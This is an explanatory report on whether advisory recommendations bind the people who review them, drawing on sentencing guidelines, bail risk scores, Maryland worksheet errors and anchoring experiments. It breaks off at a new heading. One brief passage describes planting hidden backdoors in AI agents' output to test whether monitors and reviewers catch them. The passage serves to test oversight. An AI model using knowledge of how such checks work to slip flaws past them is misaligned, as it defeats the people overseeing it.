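# Do advisory AI recommendations become binding on the people who review them?

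## What advisory recommendations are and why courts offer evidence

An advisory recommendation is a proposed decision that the person deciding is legally free to reject. Software, much of it now artificial intelligence (AI), produces such recommendations for banks weighing loan applications, doctors reading scans, employers choosing among applicants and officials granting benefits. A human usually makes the final decision and is expected to catch the software's mistakes. Courts have decades of records that bear on whether these reviewers keep correcting errors in practice or come to follow the advice by default. US federal judges have worked with official sentencing guidelines since 1987. Judges elsewhere now consult software that retrieves similar cases, calculates a sentence or estimates a defendant's risk.

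In this report, the reviewer is the judge, official or operator who receives a recommendation and makes or approves the final decision. An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation.

### One defendant and four kinds of advice

The U.S. Sentencing Commission, the federal agency that writes the sentencing guidelines, works through an invented case in its primer *Federal Sentencing* (2025). A man on probation for a drug offense robs a bank of $25,000 with a toy gun, helped by a minor he recruited to drive the getaway car. He pleads guilty. The statute lets the judge impose any sentence from no prison time to 20 years in prison.

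Robbery starts at offense level 20. Robbing a bank adds two levels, and the size of the loss adds one. The toy gun adds three because an object that closely resembles a deadly weapon counts as one. Directing an accomplice adds two, and the accomplice's age adds two more. A timely guilty plea subtracts three, which leaves 27. The man has three criminal history points, and in the Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025), two or three points mean Category II of six. The table lists 78–97 months for level 27 and Category II. This is the guideline range, the months of imprisonment that the guidelines recommend for a given offense and criminal history. The table has 258 cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026). The Commission, which has up to seven voting members, including at least three federal judges, writes the rules. A probation officer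 makes the first calculation in each case, and the judge settles any dispute about it.

A Chinese judge might instead use a similar-case system, which is software that retrieves past judgments resembling the pending case. *China* (Library of Congress, 2020) describes national rules under which cases can be similar in their basic facts, points in dispute or legal issues. Under these rules, the search runs from the Supreme People's Court's Guiding Cases down to the judgments of the court doing the searching. Some platforms add a deviation alert, an automatic warning that a draft judgment differs markedly from those in similar cases. In a 2021 speech at the Fourth China-Singapore Legal and Judicial Roundtable, Yang Wanming of the Supreme People's Court named both tools among the court's means of unifying trial standards.

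In Malaysia, an AI system can recommend a sentence to the judge or magistrate, who enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status, prior record and, in drug cases, the quantity of drugs. The system bases its recommended sentence or range on past sentences in comparable cases in the courts of Sabah and Sarawak. The University of Oxford's AI Atlas reports in *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) that the judiciary built the system with the company Sarawak Information Systems, and that the government calls its output a "non-binding guideline".

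A risk score is a statistical estimate of the chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Many US courts use one, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Its nine inputs cover age, the current charge, pending charges, past convictions, past jail or prison sentences and missed court dates. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the organization that supports the tool, explains how the PSA converts fixed points for each factor into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for violence. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the tool from about 750,000 past cases. Each locality writes its own matrix that matches scores to release conditions. The matrix supplies the recommendation, and APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* points out that the scores alone are not one.

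### Binding in law and binding in practice

From 1987, federal judges had to sentence within the guideline range unless the guidelines or a narrow statutory exception allowed otherwise. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory. A judge sentencing the bank robber today must still calculate the range, but may then choose a sentence outside it, such as 60 months or 120. Either would be a variance, which is a sentence outside the range based on the general sentencing statute rather than on the guidelines' own exceptions.

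Judges who are legally free to reject a recommendation may still defer to it. Advice with no legal force is binding in practice when reviewers follow it even where, judging alone, they would have decided otherwise. Agreement by itself is therefore weak evidence that advice is binding. In February 2020 a Malaysian magistrate received a computed recommendation of 10 months for a man convicted of possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, and imposed 12. The technology news site SoyaCincau (2020) reported that the same magistrate followed a nine-month recommendation in another case that day. The 12-month sentence was clearly an override, but the nine-month sentence is harder to interpret, because the magistrate may have thought nine months right or may have had no firm view and accepted the recommendation.

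A single statistic therefore cannot answer the question. The adherence rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation, and it is the same under both readings of the nine-month sentence. Causal influence is how much the decision changes when the recommendation changes and the facts of the case do not. Corrective power is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer replaces with a right decision, and it comes closest to what people expect of a human safeguard.

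The supreme courts of Indiana, in *Malenchik* (2010), and Wisconsin, in *Loomis* (2016), accepted risk scores at sentencing because judges remain legally free to decide how to use them, as *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts. Both courts assumed that judges would exercise that freedom.

The Court of Justice of the European Union looked instead at how banks use a score in practice in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency only supplies the score, and a bank decides on the loan. The court still treated the score itself as an automated decision, because banks draw "strongly" on it and a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases" (judgment quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2023). The ruling is sensible as law but weaker as evidence that the score determines the bank's decision, since a loan officer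 working without it might have turned down many of the same applicants.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes a similar shift in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation".

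### Following everything and ignoring good advice

Human reviewers can fail by accepting a system's suggestions blindly or by rejecting them on principle, according to *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024) by the French data protection authority, CNIL. CNIL also warns that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse.

Automation bias, the tendency behind blind acceptance, means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, or ceasing to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the machine, and that the bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. It produces two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check software for security flaws, adopts from research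 on human operators. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong advice. For example, a judge might detain a defendant because of a high score based on a missed court date that someone recorded by mistake. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem that the machine did not flag. For example, a judge might release a low-scoring defendant without noticing a threat to a witness, because threats are not among the score's nine inputs.

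Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical judgment to stay near a number seen beforehand. It requires no trust in a machine, though an observer can mistake it for such trust. A guideline range printed in a book can anchor even a judge who dislikes the guidelines.

Rejecting good advice also does harm, which is easiest to see by comparing what the judge and the tool each know. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, write the tool's prediction as *f*(*X*) and the judge's as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). *X* stands for the recorded facts available to both, such as age and criminal history. *U* stands for relevant facts that only the judge sees, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. *ε* is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or aspects of a defendant's demeanor that predict little. A judge who adopts every recommendation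 discards *U*, while one who ignores them all keeps *ε* and gives up a tool that treats the same recorded facts the same way every time.

The ideal reviewer would therefore override only when *U* justifies it. This is difficult in a courtroom because the judge infers both remorse and demeanor from the defendant's face and has no label to distinguish them. An override shows that the advice did not bind the judge in that case, but it does not show that the judge corrected an error.

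Blind acceptance may not be the more common failure. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges differ widely in how closely they follow risk tools, yet studies of these tools tend to assume without evidence that judges rely on them uncritically. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, though nearly all the research they draw on comes from the United States.

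### What court records make visible

US federal courts routinely keep records of both the advice a judge receives and the judge's decision, which most workplaces don't keep together for long. The presentence report contains the proposed guideline calculation. After sentencing, the judge completes a form that records whether the sentence fell inside or outside the guideline range and gives specific reasons if it fell outside. Within 30 days of the written judgment, the court sends the judgment, the reasons, the presentence report, the charging document and any plea agreement to the Sentencing Commission, which turns them into a yearly data file. The Commission collects these papers in virtually all cases in which a judge applied the guidelines, which came to 61,678 defendants in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

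The length of the record helps as much as its size. A laboratory experiment can show how people respond to advice in an afternoon, but not whether they grow more or less willing to depart from it over a career. The federal data cover more than 20 years of advisory guidelines and a long earlier period when the guidelines were binding, so researchers can compare the two.

Pretrial release decisions can be checked against an outcome, because a released defendant either appears in court or does not. In sentencing, no later event shows that 78 months was the right sentence for the bank robber, so corrective power is hard to define, let alone measure. There is less evidence about the other systems. In Malaysia, the AI Atlas found only a limited number of cases in which judges had used the sentencing tool.

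### Limits of the comparison

The four kinds of advice are different things, so being wrong means something different for each. Guidelines are rules written by a commission, and a judge who departs from a correctly calculated range is often disagreeing with a policy, not fixing a mistake. Similar cases are examples, which can mislead when they resemble the pending case in the wrong respects. A computed sentence summarizes what earlier judges did, including any bad decisions. A risk score is a prediction, and it is the only one of the four that can be wrong in roughly the way a medical AI is wrong when it misses a tumor.

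Some of this advice is also meant to constrain judges. Congress told the Sentencing Commission to narrow judges' discretion. According to China Justice Observer's *Why China Establishes Guiding Case System and Similar Case Retrieval System?* (2020), the Chinese judges who explained their country's similar-case rules gave closer supervision of judges as one of the aims. Where uniformity is the goal, a high adherence rate is partly what the system's makers intended.

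The technology differs too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most risk tools now in use appear to rest on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. Anyone can recompute a Public Safety Assessment score by hand from its published points, which isn't possible with the output of a large neural network.

The largest difference, however, is between judges and the people who review AI output. A US federal judge holds office for life. The prosecution and the defense both receive the presentence report at least 35 days before sentencing and can object to it and argue for a different sentence, so one side usually has a motive to find an error. Many people who review AI output lack job security, hear from no opposing side and give no written reasons. The EDPS observes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, or because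 they feel unqualified to challenge it. Some reviewers have no power to override at all. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardize grades in 2020, about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (automated decision-making), published in 2026, states that the value of oversight depends on how it is designed and implemented.

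Not every judge has the protections of a US federal judge. Jiajun Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) reports that in Chinese courts with deviation alerts, judges must justify a deviation to court leadership before they can proceed. Such a judge may have more in common with a supervised claims officer than with a US federal judge.

Findings about independent judges therefore apply unevenly to other reviewers. If judges with tenure, opposing counsel and a duty to give reasons still follow advice against their own judgment, a claims officer with none of these probably will too. If judges override advice freely, that is only weak evidence that a claims officer would. Even the first inference needs some care, because federal law requires judges to calculate and consider the guideline range, and few AI products come with such a legal duty.

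## How to measure whether advice has become binding

When a recommendation is a yes or no, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, every reviewed case falls into one of four groups.

| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | *A* | *B* |
| Advice is wrong | *C* | *D* |

Counting the cases in each group gives three measures:

- Adherence rate = (*A* + *C*) / (*A* + *B* + *C* + *D*)
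- Corrective power = *D* / (*C* + *D*)
- Wrongful override rate = *B* / (*A* + *B*)

The wrongful override rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer replaces with a wrong decision. A reviewer who followed every recommendation would leave *C* + *D* errors, while one who overrides some of them leaves *B* + *C*. Review therefore reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong recommendations (*D*) than they wrongly override right ones (*B*), which is difficult when most advice is right. If nine recommendations in ten are right, a reviewer who catches half of the wrong ones must wrongly override fewer than one in 18 of the right ones for review to reduce errors.

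The table fits prison sentences less well, because a judge can replace a wrong recommendation with a different wrong sentence. Such an override lowers the adherence rate but doesn't increase corrective power.

Causal influence needs a different kind of evidence. It compares a decision with the one the same reviewer would have made on the same facts under different advice:

- Causal influence = change in the decision / change in the recommendation, with the facts of the case held constant

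In sentencing, a value of 0 means that the judge ignores the recommendation, and a value of 1 means that the sentence rises or falls by one month for each month the recommendation does.

### Two reviewers with the same adherence rate

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that two reviewers each override 100. The first overrides exactly the wrong ones and leaves no errors. The second overrides at random, which on average corrects 10 wrong recommendations and reverses 90 right ones. The other 90 wrong recommendations stand, so the second reviewer ends up with 180 errors.

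| | Adherence rate | Corrective power | Wrongful override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Exact reviewer | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Random reviewer | 90% | 10% | 10% | 180 |

Both reviewers have an adherence rate of 90 percent, but one corrects every error and the other ends up with more errors than the advice contained. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes the general pattern. Any adherence rate below 100 percent can result in a range of final accuracy, and the range is widest when people follow the advice exactly as often as it is right. If the advice is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their final decisions may be right every time or only a third of the time.

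Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city come close to the two-reviewer example. They receive a risk score with a recommendation to release or detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured the share of each judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, and estimated what that share would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people. Keeping the number the same prevents a lenient judge from looking like a bad predictor. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody observed how they would have behaved. The paper estimated this from similar people released by more lenient judges, which was possible because defendants were assigned to judges almost at random.

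When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so counting overrides could not have shown which judges were skilled.

In an experiment, the researchers know the right answers and can fill in the table directly. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable and showed them advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The listings were chosen so that the advice was right exactly 75 percent of the time. Participants overrode 30.5 percent of all recommendations (20.8 percentage points were right advice and 9.7 were wrong). They therefore overrode about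 39 percent of the wrong advice, which is their corrective power, and about 28 percent of the right advice, which is their wrongful override rate. They reached the right answer in roughly 64 percent of cases, compared with the 75 percent they would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

Some participants also saw separate AI verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data. They followed correct advice more often than the others (74.7 percent versus 69.8 percent) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8 percent versus 41.9 percent).

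### Separating influence from agreement

A reviewer can also follow most recommendations without being influenced by them. Two more reviewers might each follow 900 of 1,000 recommendations. The first, judging alone, would have disagreed with the advice in 100 cases and overrides it in exactly those, so the advice changes none of this reviewer's decisions. The second would have disagreed in 400 cases but follows the advice anyway in 300 of them, so the advice is binding in practice only on the second reviewer.

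Laboratory studies usually ask people for a decision before showing them the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* did so. Researchers can then calculate a "switch fraction", which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of decisions switched to match the advice, divided by the number of initial disagreements. It is 0 percent for a reviewer who never switches and 75 percent for one who switches in 300 of 400 disagreements.

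Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the same restriction into a formal definition. They write the level of reliance as

γ = Pr[*a* = *y*<sup>AI</sup> | *y*<sup>AI</sup> ≠ *y*<sup>H</sup>]

where *a* is the final decision, *y*<sup>AI</sup> the AI's recommendation and *y*<sup>H</sup> the human's own prior judgment. Cases in which the two already coincide drop out, because they carry no information about who followed whom. For numerical judgments, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a counterpart called the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves toward the advice as a share of the initial gap. A judge who first thinks of 60 months, sees a recommendation of 80 and imposes 70 has given the advice a weight of one half.

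Courts keep no record of the sentence a judge would have chosen without the recommendation, so researchers who study real judges look for advice that varies for reasons unrelated to the case. Anchoring experiments create this variation by changing one number in an otherwise identical file, and a randomized trial of a pretrial risk score gave judges the score in only some cases. The variation can also arise by accident. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that lenient advice raised lenient decisions by 30–40 percent in marginal cases.

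### Mistakes on Maryland's sentencing worksheets

*Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2011) used another such accident, clerical mistakes in Maryland, to measure how far advisory guidelines move sentences. Maryland's guidelines have never been legally binding. Judges sentenced within the recommended range less than half the time and did not have to justify departures in writing.

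In each case someone, usually a prosecutor or a probation agent, scored the offense and the offender on a paper worksheet, looked up the range in a grid for drug, violent or property crimes, and copied it onto the sheet that went to the judge.

The researchers collected records of 17,052 sentences that Maryland judges imposed between July 2001 and 2004 on men aged 18 to 35, each convicted on a single count. They used a computer to recalculate every sentencing range from the facts on the worksheet and flagged those that did not match. Two interns at the state sentencing commission then pulled the original worksheets so that the researchers could discard typing errors that the commission's staff had introduced after sentencing. The commission's executive director reviewed a random 100 of the remaining errors. He disagreed with the classification of 11 and could not decide on another 20, so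 the researchers refined their criteria.

About 10 percent of the worksheets contained a real mistake. In most of these, 1,588 cases, someone had copied the wrong range from the grid. In 100 cases someone had taken the wrong seriousness score from the statutes, and in 26 someone had added up the points wrongly. Slightly more than half of the mistakes made the recommendation too high.

These mistakes help separate the effect of a recommendation from the judge's own views, which often match those of the guideline writers. Both think armed robbery deserves more time than shoplifting, so long recommendations and long sentences would go together even if no judge ever looked at a worksheet. Their views can also shift together. The study gives the example of public alarm over crack cocaine, which might lead a legislature to raise recommended sentences and judges to become harsher independently.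 A copying mistake is unrelated to what the defendant did or what the judge thinks of it. If similar defendants receive different recommendations because someone misread a grid, any systematic difference between their sentences comes from the recommendations.

The researchers accordingly split each recommendation into a correct part and a mistaken part. In simplified form, their model is

Sentence = *a* × (correct months) + *h* × (months wrongly added) − *l* × (months wrongly left out) + other factors

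where the other factors include the county, the date, the defendant's age and race, and whether he pleaded guilty. If judges ignored the worksheets, or if someone always caught the mistakes, *h* and *l* would be zero. If the whole association between advice and sentences came from influence, *h* and *l* would equal *a*. The estimates, in days of sentence per month of recommendation, differ sharply by type of crime.

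| | Correct month (*a*) | Month wrongly added (*h*) | Month wrongly left out (*l*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 11.8 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Violent | 21.5 | 12.6 | 21.7 |
| Property | 13.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

In drug cases, each additional month the guidelines recommended was associated with about 12 more days in the sentence, but each month of error changed the sentence by only about 6 days. About half of the apparent obedience to the guidelines was therefore agreement with them. In violent cases, judges also discounted mistakenly added months by about half, but they fully followed mistakes that favored the defendant.

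The effects were large for guidelines that judges could ignore without explanation. According to the paper's introduction, a typical error that made the recommended sentence 18 months too low cut the actual sentence by nearly 8 months, and a typical error that made it 27 months too high added about 4. These figures are rough. At the rates in the table, a recommendation 18 months too low would take about 4 months off a sentence for a drug offense and nearly 13 off one for a violent offense.

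In property cases the mistakes had no statistically detectable effect. Bushway and colleagues suggest that many Maryland circuit judges had less need of a worksheet because they had handled many property cases in the lower courts. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure judges' earlier careers, and mistakes did have an effect in drug cases, even though these were far more common in the circuit courts than property cases. Only 252 property worksheets contained mistakes, and the estimate for months wrongly left out is so imprecise that the data cannot exclude an effect as large as that of correct advice.

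A more serious objection is that some of the "mistakes" were deliberate. Lawyers who had already agreed on a sentence in a plea bargain might have adjusted the worksheet to fit it, in which case the sentence would have determined the recommendation. Defendants had pleaded guilty in almost 80 percent of cases where the recommendation was too high, compared with about 70 percent of cases with correct worksheets.

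Other patterns suggest that the mistakes were simple errors. They were rarer for offenses that a county's courts handled often. In drug cases, they were more common on forms from public defenders and private lawyers, who filled in relatively few. As a check, the researchers randomly labeled about 1,750 correct worksheets as mistaken and split their recommendations at arbitrary points. Judges responded to the falsely labeled "extra" months about as strongly as to any others, so the method did not create the weaker response to real mistakes. The results for violent crime are less stable. Among defendants who pleaded guilty, judges responded about equally to mistakes in either direction.

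The Maryland estimates measure causal influence but not corrective power. An average response of one half could mean that every judge moved halfway toward the wrong number, or that half the judges caught the mistake and the other half followed it completely. The database did not include judges' names, so the study could not distinguish between these possibilities.

The researchers also tracked the time served for 8,184 of the sentences. In drug cases, a wrongly added month led to about 3 extra days served, half as many as it added to the sentence. In violent cases, once the researchers accounted for the sentence itself, parole boards appeared to work against the original mistake, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. The 2011 paper calls these findings tentative. The abstract of the journal version, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), states more firmly that parole boards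 "counteract the remaining influence of the guidelines". The earlier paper's statistics better support the cautious wording. If the finding holds, parole boards, acting as second reviewers with new information about the prisoner, undid part of an error that the first reviewer had let through.

### When following the advice is right

Advice that is binding in practice can improve decisions. Suppose a reviewer working alone would be wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases and the advice is wrong in 100. By following every recommendation, even those that seem mistaken, the reviewer halves their errors. Insisting on independent judgment would harm the people whose cases are under review, unless the reviewer is good at recognizing when the advice is wrong.

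Experiments suggest that people often lack this ability. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies and found that combining humans with AI improved results when the humans alone did better than the AI alone, and worsened them when the AI did better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a similar analysis of generative AI by the same researchers, covers 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by about a third of a standard deviation.

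Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the later analysis allow that second test, and results varied widely between experiments, so the averages do not establish how any particular court or office would perform. They are still evidence against the assumption that adding a human reviewer to an accurate system makes it safer.

Guo and colleagues distinguish the performance people lose by following advice too often or too rarely from what they lose by following it in the wrong cases. They reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Telling them to trust the AI less would have lowered their adherence rate without helping them much, because they needed a way to recognize its errors. In another of the experiments,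 on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational combination of the two would have gained little from the human judgments.

Deferring to advice is justified only if the advice is known to be more accurate and the errors are about equally serious. A reviewer who gets ten trivial decisions wrong in order to prevent one disastrous one may be doing the job well, even though the total number of errors rises. Guo and colleagues therefore measure losses by their consequences rather than their number. In sentencing, a judge can know that a worksheet misstates the guidelines, as in Maryland, but cannot know that the guidelines are "more accurate" than the judge, because no later event reveals the right answer.

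Even when deference is justified, a reviewer who follows every recommendation still passes on all 100 wrong ones, so the organization cannot cite that reviewer as its safeguard against them. It can test whether anyone catches such errors by planting some. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers place deliberate flaws, such as a hidden backdoor in a piece of code, among the work of their AI agents and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Maryland's copying mistakes were in effect an unplanned test of this kind.

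### What a claim about change over time requires

Advice has become binding when its causal influence has grown, so that reviewers now defer to it where they once would have kept their own view. A rising adherence rate does not establish this. If the advice improves from 80 to 95 percent accuracy, a perfect reviewer's adherence rate also rises from 80 to 95 percent, while the reviewer still corrects every error. Adherence also rises when a sentencing commission moves its ranges toward the sentences judges already impose, when easy cases make up more of the workload, or when staff turnover brings in reviewers who happen to agree with the advice more than their predecessors did.

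Temporary pressure can also increase deference. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing reelection became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward. A study that ended on election day would have recorded growing deference without showing that the increase was temporary.

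A sound claim that advice has become binding therefore needs at least two measurements of influence or corrective power, taken far enough apart to rule out a passing effect. The measurements should cover the same reviewers, or treat new and old reviewers separately, and should use cases of similar difficulty and advice of similar quality. Few studies come close to meeting these requirements. Raees and Papangelis note that most research measures reliance one decision at a time and that how reliance develops over time remains underexplored.

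*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, lists indicators that an organization could track, including the share of planted faults that reviewers catch over time and how often they override the machine compared with its measured error rate. The paper also recommends periodically testing how many planted faults reviewers catch without the machine's help, which helps to identify the cause of a decline. If reviewers still find faults when working alone but miss more of them when they have advice, they have begun to defer. If they miss more in both settings, they may be losing the skill.

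The Maryland study pooled its three years of sentences, so it gives one measurement rather than a trend. Repeating it would require new mistakes, and by 2005 the state's sentencing commission was working on an automated worksheet meant to eliminate them.

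## Why people follow advice they are free to reject

Maryland's judges could ignore their sentencing worksheets without giving a reason, yet Bushway and colleagues found that clerical mistakes on the worksheets still affected the sentences they gave. When no rule pushes judges to follow a recommendation, at least part of the reason they follow it probably lies in the judges themselves. Researchers have proposed four causes: the influence of the number itself, the wish to avoid blame, a narrowing of attention, and lack of time. The evidence is strongest for the influence of the number.

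### How a number pulls a judgment toward it

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. People who saw 10 guessed 25 percent on average, and people who saw 65 guessed 45 percent.

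Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from a number they are given and adjust it, but stop too soon. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, object that this works only for numbers that are obviously wrong, because someone who finds a number plausible has no reason to adjust it. They propose a process called selective accessibility, in which a judge who hears a demand for a 34-month sentence asks herself whether 34 months is right and looks for facts that would fit it, perhaps the victim's injuries or an expert's warning that the defendant may reoffend. Even if she decides that 34 months is too much, those facts now come to mind most easily when she works out her own figure. If the demand had been 12 months, she would have started with the facts that favor leniency.

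An experiment about the size of the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin supports this account. After people compared the gate's height with a number, the number affected their estimates of its height more than their estimates of its width. If the number had influenced people only by staying in their memory, it should have affected both estimates equally.

According to a rival theory, scale distortion, the number changes only how people use the scale. After a demand for 34 months, 20 months may sound short to a judge whose view of the crime has not changed. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues conclude in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021) that the evidence favors neither theory. The difference matters for oversight because, if selective accessibility is right, a recommendation can distort how a reviewer reads the file, and rereading the file may not help her notice that the recommendation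 is wrong.

### Sentencing by dice

In a 2001 study, Englich and Mussweiler gave a rape case to German trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience. A computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded a sentence of either 34 or 12 months. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, about a third of the 22-month difference between the demands, although the student had no legal training.

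Even a student's demand might seem to hint at the right sentence, so Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested demands presented as random in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). Englich (2006) describes the experiments in detail in *Blind or Biased?*. In one, practicing judges and prosecutors at a training conference, with an average of 13 years' experience, read about a woman caught shoplifting from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant parts of the penal code. The file contained a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation. Participants read in the instructions that this number was random and reflected no legal expertise. They marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence.

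Some participants might not have believed the instructions, so in the next experiment junior lawyers rolled the dice themselves and wrote the result into their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to produce a three or a nine. Afterward, 79 percent of the lawyers said the number was irrelevant to their decision, but lawyers who had rolled the higher number gave longer sentences on average.

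Bystranowski and colleagues measured each effect as *d*, the difference between the two groups' average sentences divided by the typical spread of sentences within a group.

| Source of the number | Numbers compared | Participants | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist's question | 1 or 3 years | 42 | 0.83 |
| A demand labeled as random | 3 or 9 months | 39 | 0.71 |
| Dice the participants rolled | 3 or 9 months | 52 | 0.80 |

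By the usual conventions, these effects are large or close to it. According to Englich, experienced judges in this series of studies were as biased as junior lawyers and differed only in feeling much more certain of their decisions. Mussweiler and colleagues add that warning people about the effect and its direction did not reduce it in experiments on anchoring in general.

However, the samples were small and the defendants were imaginary. A participant who has just compared a short case file with a single number may also give that number more attention than a judge would after a day of testimony.

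### The evidence from 29 studies

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 effects from 29 studies of numerical legal decisions, with 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 were legal professionals or law students and the rest were laypeople. The average effect (*d*) was 0.91 in studies that compared a high number with a low one, and 0.58 in studies that compared a number with no number. Small studies with weak results often go unpublished, and when the researchers corrected for this, the averages fell to 0.62 and 0.40.

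Professionals moved slightly less than laypeople in both kinds of study (0.84 versus 0.94, and 0.49 versus 0.64), but the differences could be due to chance. These averages give little support to the idea that legal training makes people immune.

Much of the research concerns money damages, so the results for criminal cases are less complete than the overall averages suggest. In criminal cases, different numbers clearly led to different sentences, with an average *d* of 0.79. The few experiments that included a group given no number found an average of 0.46, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could be zero. This second comparison is more relevant to whether advice binds, because the group given no number indicates what judges would have done alone.

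A larger analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effects from all fields and also finds a large average effect that remains after correction for unpublished results. It finds weak or no effects when a number just happens to be in view. For a strong effect, people need to compare the number with the quantity they are judging, as a judge does when considering whether a recommended sentence is right. The legal experiments fit this pattern only loosely, because asking participants to make the comparison explicitly increased the effect in one kind of study but made no difference in the other.

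### When moving toward advice is sensible

In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) argues that much of what researchers call anchoring is reasonable learning. Someone bidding on a four-bedroom house is sensible to start from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjust for the extra room. Recommendations that are usually right likewise give the reviewer information, and ignoring them would be a mistake.

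How far a person should move depends on how accurate the advice is. If the person's errors and the adviser's are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight that makes the final estimate most accurate is

weight on the advice = *V*<sub>own</sub> / (*V*<sub>own</sub> + *V*<sub>advice</sub>)

where *V* is the average squared error of each. When both are equally accurate, the weight is one half, so a person who moves halfway toward the advice shows no bias. If the adviser's average squared error is a third of the person's, the weight is three quarters. A number from a pair of dice has no connection with the case, so it deserves no weight at all.

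This gives two ways to separate bias from learning. Researchers can use a number that people know to be arbitrary, so any movement toward it is bias. Or they can use informative advice and check whether people give it more weight than they had reason to believe its accuracy warranted. Collins criticizes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) for skipping this check. The researchers told online workers that an AI predicted students' exam results with 85 percent accuracy, and chose practice examples to match. In the real task, they reversed some of the AI's predictions, lowering its accuracy to 58 percent, and called the workers' continued trust in it anchoring bias. In a second experiment by the same researchers, people with AI advice did worse than people working alone when the AI was wrong, but better when it was right. This pattern will always appear when people trust an adviser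 they have good reason to think accurate.

Nobody can measure how far a sentence is from the right one, so the only test available in sentencing is whether arbitrary numbers influence decisions. They did in the dice experiments, so learning cannot be the whole explanation. In the studies that Bystranowski and colleagues combined, legally irrelevant numbers moved decisions almost as much as relevant ones when compared with no number (0.52 versus 0.59). Some of the "irrelevant" numbers, such as damages awarded in unrelated cases, may still have given participants a rough idea of what courts award.

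Learning could still explain much of what happens in real courts, where recommendations are rarely arbitrary. Even the Maryland mistakes don't rule it out. Most of the worksheets were right, and the judges did not know which ones were wrong, so trusting them was reasonable.

### Protection from blame

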